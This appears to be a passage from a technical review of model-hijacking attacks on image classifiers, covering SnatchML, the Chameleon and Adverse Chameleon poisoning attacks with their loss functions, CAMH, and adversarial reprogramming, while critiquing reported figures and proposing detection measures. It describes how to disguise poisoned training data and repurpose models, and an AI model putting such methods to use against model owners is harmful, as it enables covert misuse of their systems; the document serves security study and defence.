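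The ratio also mixes two effects. A smaller n gives the attacker fewer scores, while a larger m makes the task harder for any method. In another experiment, Ghorbel and colleagues kept the emotion model fixed and increased the number of people to identify. Accuracy fell on both Olivetti and CK+, and was always lower on CK+. They found that the ratio of variation between pictures of the same person to variation between pictures of different people was 0.88 in CK+ and 0.65 in Olivetti, which means individuals are harder to tell apart in CK+. Two tasks with the same m and n can therefore differ in difficulty.

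Some services return scores for only their top few classes. Ghorbel and colleagues simulated this with a MobileNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 logits. The attack's accuracy rose with each increase but had mostly levelled off by 100 logits. Hiding the lowest 90% of the scores would therefore do little to stop the attack on such a model.

### Hijacking for unrelated tasks

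An emotion model and a face recogniser work on the same kind of picture, but Ghorbel and colleagues also hijacked models trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the limit for an attacker who receives only the name of one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, assuming the hijacking classes are equally common.

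| Hijacking task | Classes (m) | Limit with names only | From logits | From features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 100% | 62% | 91% |
| Olivetti faces | 40 | 25% | 64% | 94% |
| CK+ identities | 85 | 11.8% | 45% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The two face tasks provide the most direct evidence that a model can tell apart more classes than it has outputs. Ten scores meant for animals and vehicles were enough to pick the right person out of 40 almost two times in three. On CIFAR-100, the attack fell short of the limit for names, even though these photographs look much more like the model's training data. Pictures within a CIFAR-100 class vary widely, while the face collections contain similar pictures of each person.

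The features did better than the logits on every task in the table, which helps only an attacker who runs the model.

For the least related pair, Ghorbel and colleagues used models trained on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to recognise speech. The correct answer came first 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and was among the top five 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50%. The models' responses therefore carried some information about the speech, but too little for a practical recogniser.

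### Does spare capacity explain it?

Ghorbel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models have more parameters than their original task requires, and use the spare capacity to learn features the task doesn't need. For example, an emotion model might learn to detect face shape or glasses, which would help to identify people.

They tested this by varying the width of four kinds of network from 0.25 to 2.5 times the usual number of channels. Wider networks were generally easier to hijack, but the gains were modest. The small convolutional network improved by about 13% on identifying people in CK+ and then levelled off. ResNet-9, a nine-layer network, improved by about 2% on the same task and 9% on Olivetti.

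This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A wider network also produces a longer list of features, which can preserve more of the original picture even if the network has learned nothing about faces.

The paper's other results make it harder to believe that the emotion models had learned to identify people. On CK+ identities, the MobileNet trained on emotions scored 17.6% from features. MobileNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scored 49% and 68%. The small convolutional network scored 32.9% after training on emotions, but 67% when its weights were random and it had received no training at all. (The columns for the untrained network are headed "Trained on CK+", but the caption calls it randomly initialised, and its 48% accuracy on emotions fits that description.)

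These figures come from separate experiments, whose settings may differ. If the figures are comparable, training on emotions made the network worse at telling people apart. That would make sense, because an emotion model has to give the same answer for every happy face, and differences between people make that harder.

### Or do random projections?

Ghorbel and colleagues' other explanation accounts better for the untrained network. A picture is a long list of numbers, and a network with random weights mixes them into a shorter list. A suitable random linear projection can shorten such lists while roughly preserving the distances between them, a result in geometry known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Pictures that start close together stay close, so the nearest reference usually remains the right one even without any learning.

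Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma is limited here because neural networks aren't linear, though they cite a proof that networks with random weights still preserve much of the structure of their data. The number of dimensions is another limit. Under a standard version of the lemma, about 210 dimensions are enough to keep all the squared distances among 85 points within 50% of their original values. A layer of features may have that many, but ten logits are far fewer. Since 210 is sufficient but not necessary, ten may still work on easy data, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

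The untrained network's results follow this pattern. On MNIST, it scored 80% from features but only 30% from logits. On CIFAR-100, it scored 5% from features and 2.3% from logits, compared with 1% for guessing.

Other research suggests that random networks work better on simple images than on complex ones. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports 99.4% accuracy on MNIST for a network with random weights in every layer except the last, which was trained. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-40 with random weights scored below the 53.2% that an earlier team had reported for random networks.

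*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) fixed the first few layers of a larger network at random values and trained the rest. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. This shows that keeping distances roughly intact isn't always enough to make a hard task learnable. It doesn't prove that the random layers destroyed the information, since training failed to converge with three of them.

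### How much does the hijacked model add?

If random projection is the main explanation, the hijacked model may be contributing very little. SnatchML would be comparing pictures indirectly, and the attacker could compare the pixels directly instead. A model's output can't contain more information about a person than the input picture does, so the model can only help by making that information easier to use, for instance by filtering out changes in lighting.

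An obvious way to isolate the hijacked model's contribution is to keep the same references and test pictures but find the nearest reference from the raw pixels. Ghorbel and colleagues don't report this comparison. They compare SnatchML with random guessing and with a model trained on both tasks, neither of which isolates that contribution.

Results from another paper suggest that raw pixels would be a strong baseline for SnatchML. *Simple coarse graining and sampling strategies for image recognition* (Whitelam, 2018) classified MNIST digits by finding the most similar stored image, pixel by pixel. This was right 90% of the time with 900 stored digits and about 97.2% with all 60,000 training digits. SnatchML's best result on MNIST was 93%, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

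The comparison depends on how many reference digits SnatchML used. If it really used only one per class, 93% from ten stored digits would be remarkable, and much of that result would be due to the model. If it used a few thousand, Whitelam's results suggest that raw pixels would do about as well.

Older work on faces supports the same conclusion. In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn tested two recognition systems on 105 people from the Cohn-Kanade collection, which CK+ later extended. They stored each person's neutral face and tried to identify the same person at the peak of an expression. FaceIt, a commercial system, was right 97% of the time, and a method based on statistical patterns in the pixels was right 94% of the time. All of SnatchML's results on CK+ identities are well below both.

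The comparison is not exact. Gross and colleagues corrected the positions of the eyes by hand where necessary, which makes faces much easier to match. Their pixel method was also more sophisticated than looking for the nearest raw picture, because it had learned how pictures of one person typically vary. But Thimm, Ben-Yacoub and Luettin found in *Evaluating the Complexity of Databases for Person Identification and Verification* that even the plain nearest-picture method worked reasonably well for identifying people in face databases.

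So the high accuracies on faces and digits show that a model's scores can separate more classes than it has outputs, but not that the attacker gained anything by using the model. CIFAR-100 gives better evidence that a model can help, because raw distances are a poor guide to what a photograph contains. On that dataset, features from the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet gave 23% accuracy, compared with 5% for the small untrained network. The networks also differ in size and design, so training may not explain the whole gap. But it plausibly helped, since ImageNet also consists of photographs of objects, and features learned from them could be useful for recognising CIFAR-100 classes.

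## Why does it matter how far the attacker's data lie from the original data?

Papers on hijacking use "distribution mismatch" for two problems. The first is that features learned from one kind of picture may not separate the classes of another kind. The second is that unfamiliar pictures stand out in a training set. Both problems tend to get worse as the datasets differ more. But an attacker who disguises the data can also have trouble when the datasets are similar, and researchers disagree about which pairs of datasets are harder.

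### Two problems with one name

Poor features matter most to an attacker who can't retrain the model. For example, YORO, a linear label map, got weak results on house numbers.

The distance between the datasets matters less when the attacker can supply training data, because training adapts the model's features to that data. When Salem and colleagues added undisguised CelebA faces to a CIFAR-10 model's training data, the model classified about 80% of test faces correctly. A clean model built only for faces reached 80.4%, so the difference between faces and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles barely reduced accuracy on the faces.

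Data that stand out are a problem for the attacker only if someone else might look at them, so this isn't a concern in the attack by He and colleagues. An attacker who poisons an owner's dataset does need to disguise the added data, and research on detecting unfamiliar inputs gives some idea of when. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, classifies CIFAR-100 as "near" CIFAR-10, and MNIST and SVHN as "far" from it. The far datasets are easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics.

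*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a harder case, called "adjacent", in which the familiar and unfamiliar data may show the same face with different expressions. Hijacking an emotion model to identify people would be similar, because the attacker's pictures would be ordinary faces and only their labels would look wrong.

Mislabeling data can itself be an attack. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) studies an attacker who adds one undeclared class to the training data under the label of a known class. The trained model then gives that label to new members of the undeclared class. The simplest hijacking does this with ten undeclared classes, each under a different label.

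### How Chameleon disguises an example

Salem and colleagues call their first disguised attack Chameleon. It uses a network, the *Camouflager*, to combine the attacker's example x_h, such as a handwritten digit, with a host photograph x_o that resembles the owner's data.

The Camouflager has two encoders, E_o and E_h, which turn the photograph and the digit into two lists of numbers. It joins the lists, and a decoder D turns the result into a new image, the camouflaged sample:

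x_c = D(E_o(x_o), E_h(x_h)).

The attacker trains the encoders and decoder together to minimise

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖.

The bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. F extracts an image's features using a separate, publicly available network (Salem and colleagues used MobileNetV2), so the attacker needs no access to the owner's model.

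The first term, the *visual loss*, pulls the new image's pixels towards the photograph's. On its own, it would make the decoder copy the photograph exactly. The second term, the *semantic loss*, pulls the new image's features towards the digit's, and an exact copy of the digit would minimize it. A compromise is possible because small changes in pixels, which a person might overlook, can greatly change a network's features.

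On each pass through the data, Salem and colleagues pair the attacker's examples with host photographs at random. The Camouflager therefore learns to hide a 7 in a photograph of a frog, a ship or a truck. If the label map assigns 7 to "horse", all these images enter the owner's training set with the label "horse".

Pairing digits with photographs at random helps the attack work. If every 7 were hidden in a picture of a horse, the model could learn the label from the visible horse instead of the digit. The attacker would also be unable to classify new digits later, because choosing the right photograph for a digit would require already knowing which digit it was.

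However, random pairing leaves evidence. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten disguised images would have labels that don't match what they show. An owner who compared the images with their labels would find, for example, ships labelled "horse". Salem and colleagues measure stealth by comparing only the images, so their measures don't detect these mismatches.

### Digits are easy to hide

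Salem and colleagues used 1,000 host photographs from CIFAR-10 to disguise 40,000 MNIST digits. They trained a ResNet-18 on the disguised digits and the original training photographs. The model classified 99% of disguised test digits correctly, half a percentage point less than with undisguised digits. Its accuracy on the original task was half a point below a clean model's, with or without the disguise.

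Each host photograph was used for about 40 digits on average, so the training data could contain groups of near-copies, which an owner could also look for.

The hijacked model classified only about 10% of undisguised digits correctly, no better than guessing. Salem and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an owner who tried ordinary digits would notice nothing. It also suggests that the model had learned to recognize patterns made by the Camouflager rather than handwriting itself. The attacker therefore has to run the Camouflager on every query, which reduces any saving from using someone else's model.

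Hijacking accuracy also depends on the feature network, and fell to 80.7% on digits when MnasNet replaced MobileNetV2. But the Camouflager trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also worked against a CIFAR-100 model, where it reached 99.5%. CIFAR-100 photographs look much like CIFAR-10's, so an attacker may need only a rough idea of what the owner's data look like.

### Faces are harder, and a third loss

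When Salem and colleagues used Chameleon to hide CelebA faces in a CIFAR-10 model, hijacking accuracy was only 65.7%, 14.3 points lower than without the disguise. They suggest this is because faces contain more information than MNIST's grey digits, and because CelebA is more like CIFAR-10 than MNIST is. The features of a disguised face may therefore remain too close to those of its host photograph.

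Their second attack, Adverse Chameleon, adds a third term:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖.

Because of the minus sign, this last term, called the *adverse semantic loss*, pushes the new image's features away from the host photograph's during training. The visual loss still pulls the new image's pixels towards the photograph's.

The L1 distance treats each feature separately, so a single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose its value is 2 in the photograph and 6 in the face:

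| Value in the disguised image | Semantic loss alone | Semantic loss with the third term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 − 7 = −4 |

Between 2 and 6, the total falls twice as fast as the semantic loss alone, so the third term doubles the pull towards the face. Beyond 6, the total stays at −4, so these two terms no longer pull the feature back if it overshoots.

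Doubling the weight of the semantic loss would produce the same pull between 2 and 6. Salem and colleagues don't compare the two, so their results can't show whether pushing away from the photograph does anything a stronger semantic loss would not.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18. The last column compares a clean model with one hijacked using disguised data.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Undisguised | Chameleon | Adverse Chameleon | Original-task accuracy |
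|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 99.5% | 99% | not reported | 89.7% → 89.2% |
| CelebA | MNIST | 99.7% | 99.5% | not reported | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 80.0% | 65.7% | 73.7% | 89.7% → 85.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | not reported | 56.8% or 58.6% | 80.4% → 84.2% |

### Which direction gave 73.7%?

Salem and colleagues report the last two rows inconsistently. In their results section, they give 73.7% for CIFAR-10 photographs hidden in a CelebA model and 56.8% for faces hidden in a CIFAR-10 model. In their introduction, later experiments and conclusion, they give 73.7% for faces in a CIFAR-10 model. For CIFAR-10 photographs in a CelebA model, the introduction has 58.6%, which matches neither figure in the results section. Both the 2021 version and the NDSS version contain these discrepancies.

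Other figures in the paper support the assignment in the table. Chameleon's 65.7% on faces was 14.3 points below the undisguised attack, so the undisguised attack must have scored 80.0%. That 80.0% is paired with 73.7% in the results section, so both figures should belong to faces in a CIFAR-10 model. In the same section, original-task accuracy in the 56.8% case is 2.6 points higher than under the undisguised attack, and a gain of that size is reported only for the CelebA model.

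The opposite assignment would also mean that a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with undisguised faces classified 86.8% of faces correctly, well above the 80.4% for a clean model built for faces. Either 56.8% or 58.6% is probably a typo with two digits swapped, but nothing in the paper shows which is correct.

With the table's assignment, the third loss raised accuracy on faces by eight points, but this may be partly luck. Salem and colleagues varied the number of host photographs in the Adverse Chameleon attack on the same pair of datasets. Hijacking accuracy was 44.7% with 10 photographs, 60.5% with 100, 73.7% with 1,000 and 65.8% with 10,000. It's hard to see why using ten times as many photographs would lower accuracy by eight points unless results vary that much between runs. The researchers also chose 1,000 because it gave the best overall performance, so 73.7% is a favourable figure. Several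 runs of each attack would show whether the third loss helps.

### Why one team finds similar data harder and another finds it easier

He et al. reach the opposite conclusion about similarity. Their attack, CAMH, did worst in cases such as hijacking an MNIST model to recognise traffic signs, which they attribute to both the large difference between the datasets and the larger number of classes.

The two attacks require the model to do different things. CAMH doesn't have to make a traffic sign look like a digit, although it does add learned noise to the input. Similar datasets should help, because features that are useful for one task may also be useful for the other.

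In Chameleon, each disguised image has to look like one class and carry the features of another. The owner's model is trained on images that look like ships but are labelled "horse", and on genuine ships labelled "ship". To classify both correctly, it has to distinguish the disguised images from the genuine ones. This should be easy if the hidden features are unlike those of any photograph, as a digit's may be, but if they resemble a photograph's features, the two sets of labels conflict.

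The disguise also blurs differences between the attacker's own classes. As a rough model, suppose the Camouflager moves each feature a fraction s of the way from the photograph's value to that of the attacker's example:

F(x_c) = (1 − s)F(x_o) + sF(x_h).

With s = 0.8, two digits that differ by 10 units on some feature still differ by 8 after the disguise. The disguise also adds 20% of a photograph's value, which acts as noise because the photograph has nothing to do with the digit. If photographs typically vary by 5 units on that feature, the noise is about 1 unit, so the digits remain easy to separate. But two faces that differ only in whether the mouth is slightly open might differ by 1 unit, which the disguise shrinks to 0.8, less than the noise. Classes with subtle differences can therefore be hard to hide even if the two datasets are far apart.

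Salem and colleagues' results can't separate this explanation from theirs, because MNIST is both the least similar dataset they used and the easiest to learn. With the disguise, accuracy was 99% on digits and 65.7% on faces, a gap of 33.3 points. Without it, accuracy was 99.5% on digits and 80.0% on faces, so 19.5 points of the gap would exist anyway and the disguise accounts for the other 13.8.

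The evidence from CAMH also doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The traffic-sign task has 43 classes and MNIST only ten. In He and colleagues' other difficult pair, a CIFAR-10 model was hijacked for CIFAR-100, which has similar-looking photographs but ten times as many classes. (One sentence in their paper reverses this pair, but their explanation, that the hijacking task has more classes, fits only this order.) The number of classes could explain both results without any effect of distance.

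*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later attack that uses Chameleon's two losses, also casts doubt on the idea that similar data are always harder to hide. Its hijacking accuracy was slightly higher with CIFAR-10 hidden in CIFAR-100 than with SVHN hidden in CIFAR-10, and was above 97% in both cases.

He and colleagues also tested Chameleon and Adverse Chameleon on two digit datasets. With SVHN's house numbers hidden in an MNIST model, both attacks had exploitability ratios below 10%. A clean model is 95.5% accurate on SVHN, so their hijacking accuracy was below 9.6%, no better than guessing. They did better with MNIST digits hidden in an SVHN model.

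An ordinary distance can't explain this difference, because MNIST is as far from SVHN as SVHN is from MNIST. Perhaps MNIST's white strokes on a black background leave little room to hide the features of SVHN's colour photographs. Or Chameleon's total failure in one direction might come from a problem in the version that He and colleagues tested. They said its code wasn't public and rebuilt it from the paper's description, although Salem and colleagues' paper links to a code repository.

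### What pixel distance can show

Salem and colleagues measured how well their disguise worked by averaging the distance from each of 1,000 disguised images to its nearest original photograph. This time they used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. For digits hidden among CIFAR-10 photographs, the average fell from 0.93 before the disguise to 0.51 after it. The paper calls this "about 82% less", but it is a fall of 45%, because the 82% is how much larger the undisguised distance is than the disguised one. With CelebA as the original dataset, the distance fell from 1.2 to 0.77, which is 36% less rather than the paper's 56%.

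Even with the percentages corrected, it's unclear whether 0.51 is small. It would help to compare it with the distance from a genuine, unused CIFAR-10 photograph to its nearest neighbour in the owner's data. If that distance were 0.5, the disguised images would be about as close to the owner's data as real ones, but if it were 0.2, they would still stand out.

An image can also be close to the original data just because it is bland. For any collection of images, the average squared distance between two random images is twice the average squared distance from an image to the collection's mean. The mean of thousands of photographs is a blur that doesn't look like a photograph, yet it is typically closer to each of them than they are to one another.

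Pixel distance is also sensitive to changes that people hardly see. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) moved the edges of an image one pixel down and one pixel to the right. The image looked almost the same, but its nearest training image changed.

More elaborate nearest-neighbour measures can fail in the opposite way. Some draw a ball around each real image, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour, and count any new image inside a ball as realistic. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) tested this with 5,000 photographs and distorted copies of them, and showed that visibly distorted images can still fall inside the balls. This matters because Salem and colleagues' disguised images contain visible artifacts, which they list as a limitation of the attack.

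### What a t-SNE plot can show

Salem and colleagues base their claim that CelebA is closer than MNIST to CIFAR-10 on a t-SNE plot of 100 random samples from each dataset. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The CelebA faces and CIFAR-10 photographs appeared together, and the MNIST digits were separate.

By the paper's own pixel distances, however, faces are farther from CIFAR-10 than digits are. Disguised faces were 0.52 from CIFAR-10, which according to the paper is 2.5 times less than the distance for undisguised faces. Undisguised faces were therefore about 1.3 away, compared with 0.93 for undisguised digits. Pixel distance is too crude to settle the matter, but the two measures can't both be good guides to similarity.

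A t-SNE plot doesn't reliably show how far apart groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same plot can come from data with strongly or barely separated clusters. One reason is that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 2 units apart, adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

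Outliers are a more serious problem when judging a disguise. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show a point as extremely far from the rest, however extreme it is in the data. In one of their examples, 50 of 5,050 users of a financial service were committing fraud. t-SNE mixed them in with the honest users, while principal component analysis, a simpler method that preserves large distances better, mostly kept them apart.

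Salem and colleagues also use t-SNE plots to show that disguised samples lie among the original photographs, and Shi and colleagues make a similar argument from features. But the disguised samples may still be outliers that an owner could find by other means.

### Better measures of mismatch

The two meanings of mismatch need different measures. Researchers use *transferability* measures to find out whether a frozen model's outputs suit a new task. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) describes these measures as a way to choose a pretrained model without fully retraining each candidate.

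One of these, LEEP, needs only the model's probabilities and labelled examples of the new task. It first estimates P(y | z), the probability that an image belongs to hijacking class y when the model answers with original class z. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives the score as

LEEP = (1/N) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ_z(xᵢ),

where N is the number of images and θ_z(xᵢ) is the model's probability of class z for image xᵢ. In other words, LEEP translates the model's answers into the new classes and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. A perfect score is 0.

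The imaginary four-class model answered "airplane" for 70 of 100 images of the digit 1 and "cat" for 55 of 100 images of the digit 0. If each answer is treated as certain, the model's LEEP score on the digits 0, 1 and 2 is −0.945. This corresponds to a typical probability of 39% for the correct digit (e^−0.945), compared with 33% for guessing, so the model's answers contain little information about the digits.

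*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) describes two other measures, both based on the features. LogME estimates how well a linear model could predict the new labels from the features, and GBC measures how much the new classes overlap in feature space. Either would test Salem and colleagues' explanation more directly than a plot of the three datasets.

These scores are still only estimates. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) found that common benchmarks make transferability measures look better than they are, and that simple rules that ignore the new dataset can outperform these measures. The scores also reflect only the model's current features, so they should be less informative about an attacker who can change those features through training.

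For comparing two whole datasets, *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) proposed a measure that works even if they have no labels in common. It finds the cheapest way to turn one dataset into the other, as if each example were a small pile of earth to move:

distance = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d((xᵢ, yᵢ), (x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ)).

Here γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from example i in one dataset to example j in the other. The term d combines the distance between the two examples with the distance between their classes. Because the method compares classes by how their members are distributed, it can measure a distance between "horse" and "7" even though the words are unrelated.

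Transport distance would catch a fault that nearest-neighbour distance misses, because it has to match the disguised images to the whole collection of real photographs. If every disguised image were a copy of the same real photograph, the average nearest-neighbour distance would be zero, but the transport distance would be large.

But this distance predicts transfer only moderately well. In *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed a faster version and compared it with the accuracy lost when a network is transferred between collections of handwritten characters. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. When they varied the training images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the correlation between distance and accuracy was stronger, at −0.74.

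The best way to test whether the attacker's data stand out is to try to find them. A detector gives each image a suspicion score. A common measure of how well it works is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from the attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 50% means the detector does no better than chance, and 100% means it ranks every attacker's image above every genuine one. People could do the same test by eye, with the labels shown.

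The detector should examine features as well as pixels. If the semantic loss works as intended, an image that looks like a ship will have the MobileNetV2 features of a handwritten digit. An owner can check for this mismatch, since they can download MobileNetV2 as easily as the attacker can.

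## Can an unchanged model be given a new task through its inputs alone?

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still change the pictures sent to it. Adversarial reprogramming does this with a single pattern of pixels, which the attacker trains in advance and adds to every picture. Large image classifiers have classified digits this way with over 95% accuracy, but accuracy has been lower on harder tasks. Because the model never changes, its accuracy on the original task stays the same. The attacker must instead fit new data to features the model learned for another purpose.

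### A frame of trained pixels

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, introduced the method. They used ImageNet classifiers with input pictures 299 pixels square, so an MNIST digit in the middle covers less than 1% of the picture. The attacker fills the rest with a frame:

P = tanh(W ⊙ B).

W contains an adjustable number for each pixel in each colour channel. B is a mask that is 0 where the digit goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies W and B position by position. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the model's input range. The attacker adds P to the digit x and sends the result to the model.

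To train the frame, the attacker minimises the average over labelled digits of

−log p(M(k) | x + P) + λ‖W‖²,

where M(k) is the original class that stands for digit k, and p is the probability the model gives it. The second term discourages large values in W, which reduces overfitting. This is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the frame and leaves the weights alone.

Elsayed and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to calculate how each frame pixel affects the loss. An attacker with only query access has to estimate those effects by changing the frame slightly and measuring how the model's scores change. According to *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, methods for closed models often rely on this approach, known as zeroth-order optimisation.

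### Why a frame can change what a model computes

A fixed border around the picture could not make a linear model do something new. The output would be the sum of one term from the picture and another from the border, so changing the border would raise or lower the output by the same amount for every picture.

Neural networks aren't linear, and a tiny example shows why that matters. Suppose a model sees one picture pixel x, which is either 1 or −1, and two frame pixels p and q. Its output is

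max(0, x + p) + max(0, −x + q).

With p and q both 0, the output is 1 for either value of x, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the attacker keeps p at 0 and sets q to −2, the second term is always 0, and the output is 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1. The frame switches off one part of the model and leaves a part that separates the two inputs. Without the max operations, the output would be p + q for every picture, and no frame could make it distinguish them.

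### What the first experiments found

Elsayed and colleagues trained frames for six ImageNet networks and matched each task's ten classes to ImageNet classes in list order. The table gives the range of test accuracies across the six networks.

| New task | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting white squares, from 1 to 10 | Trained on ImageNet | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Trained on ImageNet | 95.0% to 97.5% |
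| MNIST digits with scrambled pixels | Trained on ImageNet | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Trained on ImageNet | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| MNIST digits | Random weights | 10.3% to 93.3% |

Scrambling the pixels of the digit images, which removes any resemblance to photographs, made almost no difference to the attack. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that shared structure between the two kinds of data doesn't explain the attack, and that reprogramming across very different kinds of data should be possible. Later researchers reprogrammed image models to classify text.

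The result also suggests that classifying digits relies little on what the networks learned from photographs. Digits are easy to separate in many ways, as Whitelam's pixel matching showed. On CIFAR-10, a harder test, the best reprogrammed network scored 69.1%, compared with 88.2% for He and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained on the task. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether a frame is too inflexible for CIFAR-10 or training had failed to find a good one.

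### Do input gradients explain success?

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, looked for a way to tell which models an attacker can reprogram. For each labelled picture i, they consider the gradient gᵢ, a list showing how fast the loss changes as each frame pixel increases. Let g be the average of these lists over all the pictures. If the loss were linear in the frame δ, adding the frame would change the average loss by

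δ · g = Σⱼ δⱼgⱼ.

Each frame pixel must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice therefore gives each pixel the opposite sign to its entry in g, which lowers the loss by Σⱼ|gⱼ|, written ‖g‖₁. A larger frame has more entries to add up. The total also depends on whether the pictures agree, since opposite signs cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measure agreement by

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁).

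Suppose there are two frame pixels, and one picture's gradient is (0.3, −0.2). If another picture's gradient is (0.1, −0.4), the two gradients have the same sign at each pixel and r is 1. If the second gradient is instead (−0.1, 0.4), their average is (0.1, 0.1) and r falls to 0.4. The paper's claim that r is 1 whenever the gradients are at right angles is wrong in general, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and give r = 0.5.

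Zheng and colleagues tried 14 combinations of model and task, with handwritten Chinese digits among the datasets. The table shows r for six of these combinations, before and after training the frame.

| Model trained on | New task | Network | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 90.6% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
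| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Nothing (random weights) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

A model that reads Chinese digits was much harder to repurpose for MNIST than a model that recognises photographs, so similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee success. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a small, simple dataset computes a simple function, which is harder to repurpose with a frame. The size of the frame also mattered. Shrinking it from 224 pixels across to 64 lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.6% to 70.6%.

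Across the 14 combinations, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with r after training, but no significant correlation with r before training. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the strong correlation is unsurprising and that it's unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. Once an attacker can measure r after training, they can also measure the accuracy.

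The two worst predictions were for the models trained on Chinese digits, where r started above 92% but reprogramming failed. Before the frame was trained, the models tended to put nearly all the new pictures in one class or a few. If a model gives every 3 and every 8 the same wrong answer, their gradients may all push the frame away from that answer. r would then be high even if no frame could separate a 3 from an 8.

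### Can an attacker reprogram a random network?

Zheng and colleagues got between 9.0% and 28.7% accuracy on networks with random weights, and concluded that reprogramming usually fails on them. But Elsayed and colleagues had reached 93.3% on one of their six untrained networks. They suspected that the failures among the others had a simple cause, such as badly scaled weights.

Englert and Lazić's experiments support that suspicion. Their networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which use averages recorded during training to keep the numbers passing through them on a steady scale. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do almost nothing. To set the averages, they fed 50 pictures of random noise through each network, then froze everything and trained a pattern. They enlarged the digit and blended it with the pattern instead of framing it.

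The untrained networks' accuracy on MNIST was 91.8% for EfficientNet, between 88.8% and 91.1% for four others, and 72.0% for the sixth. The change of blending method may have contributed, but untrained networks can clearly be reprogrammed. MNIST images are simple, and accuracy was lower in several cases on two harder datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters.

They also proved that a suitable pattern exists for one kind of random network. It has d inputs and k hidden units, and computes

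N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x).

The theorem has these conditions:

- The entries of each wⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability.
- The network is no wider than its input (k ≤ d).
- The new task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube at distance ρ from its centre. Each example starts at its class's corner, and each coordinate then changes sign with probability ½ − τ.
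- As d grows, k grows in proportion to d^a and ρ grows no faster than d^b. The difficulty 1/τ grows without limit but no faster than d^c. The constants a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, with b < 1 − a/2 and c < a/2.

The expected accuracy with the right pattern then approaches 100% as d grows. If the width grows like √d, for example, ρ must grow more slowly than d^¾ and 1/τ more slowly than d^¼.

The proof uses the same idea as the tiny model with two frame pixels. The pattern lowers the input to hidden units that push the output towards the wrong class, and leaves the input to those that push it towards the right class unchanged. One pattern can set each unit's offset separately because the network is no wider than its input, so the units' weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent.

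The proof shows that a good pattern exists, given the weights and the two class corners, but not that training would find it. It covers only two artificial classes and a two-layer network.

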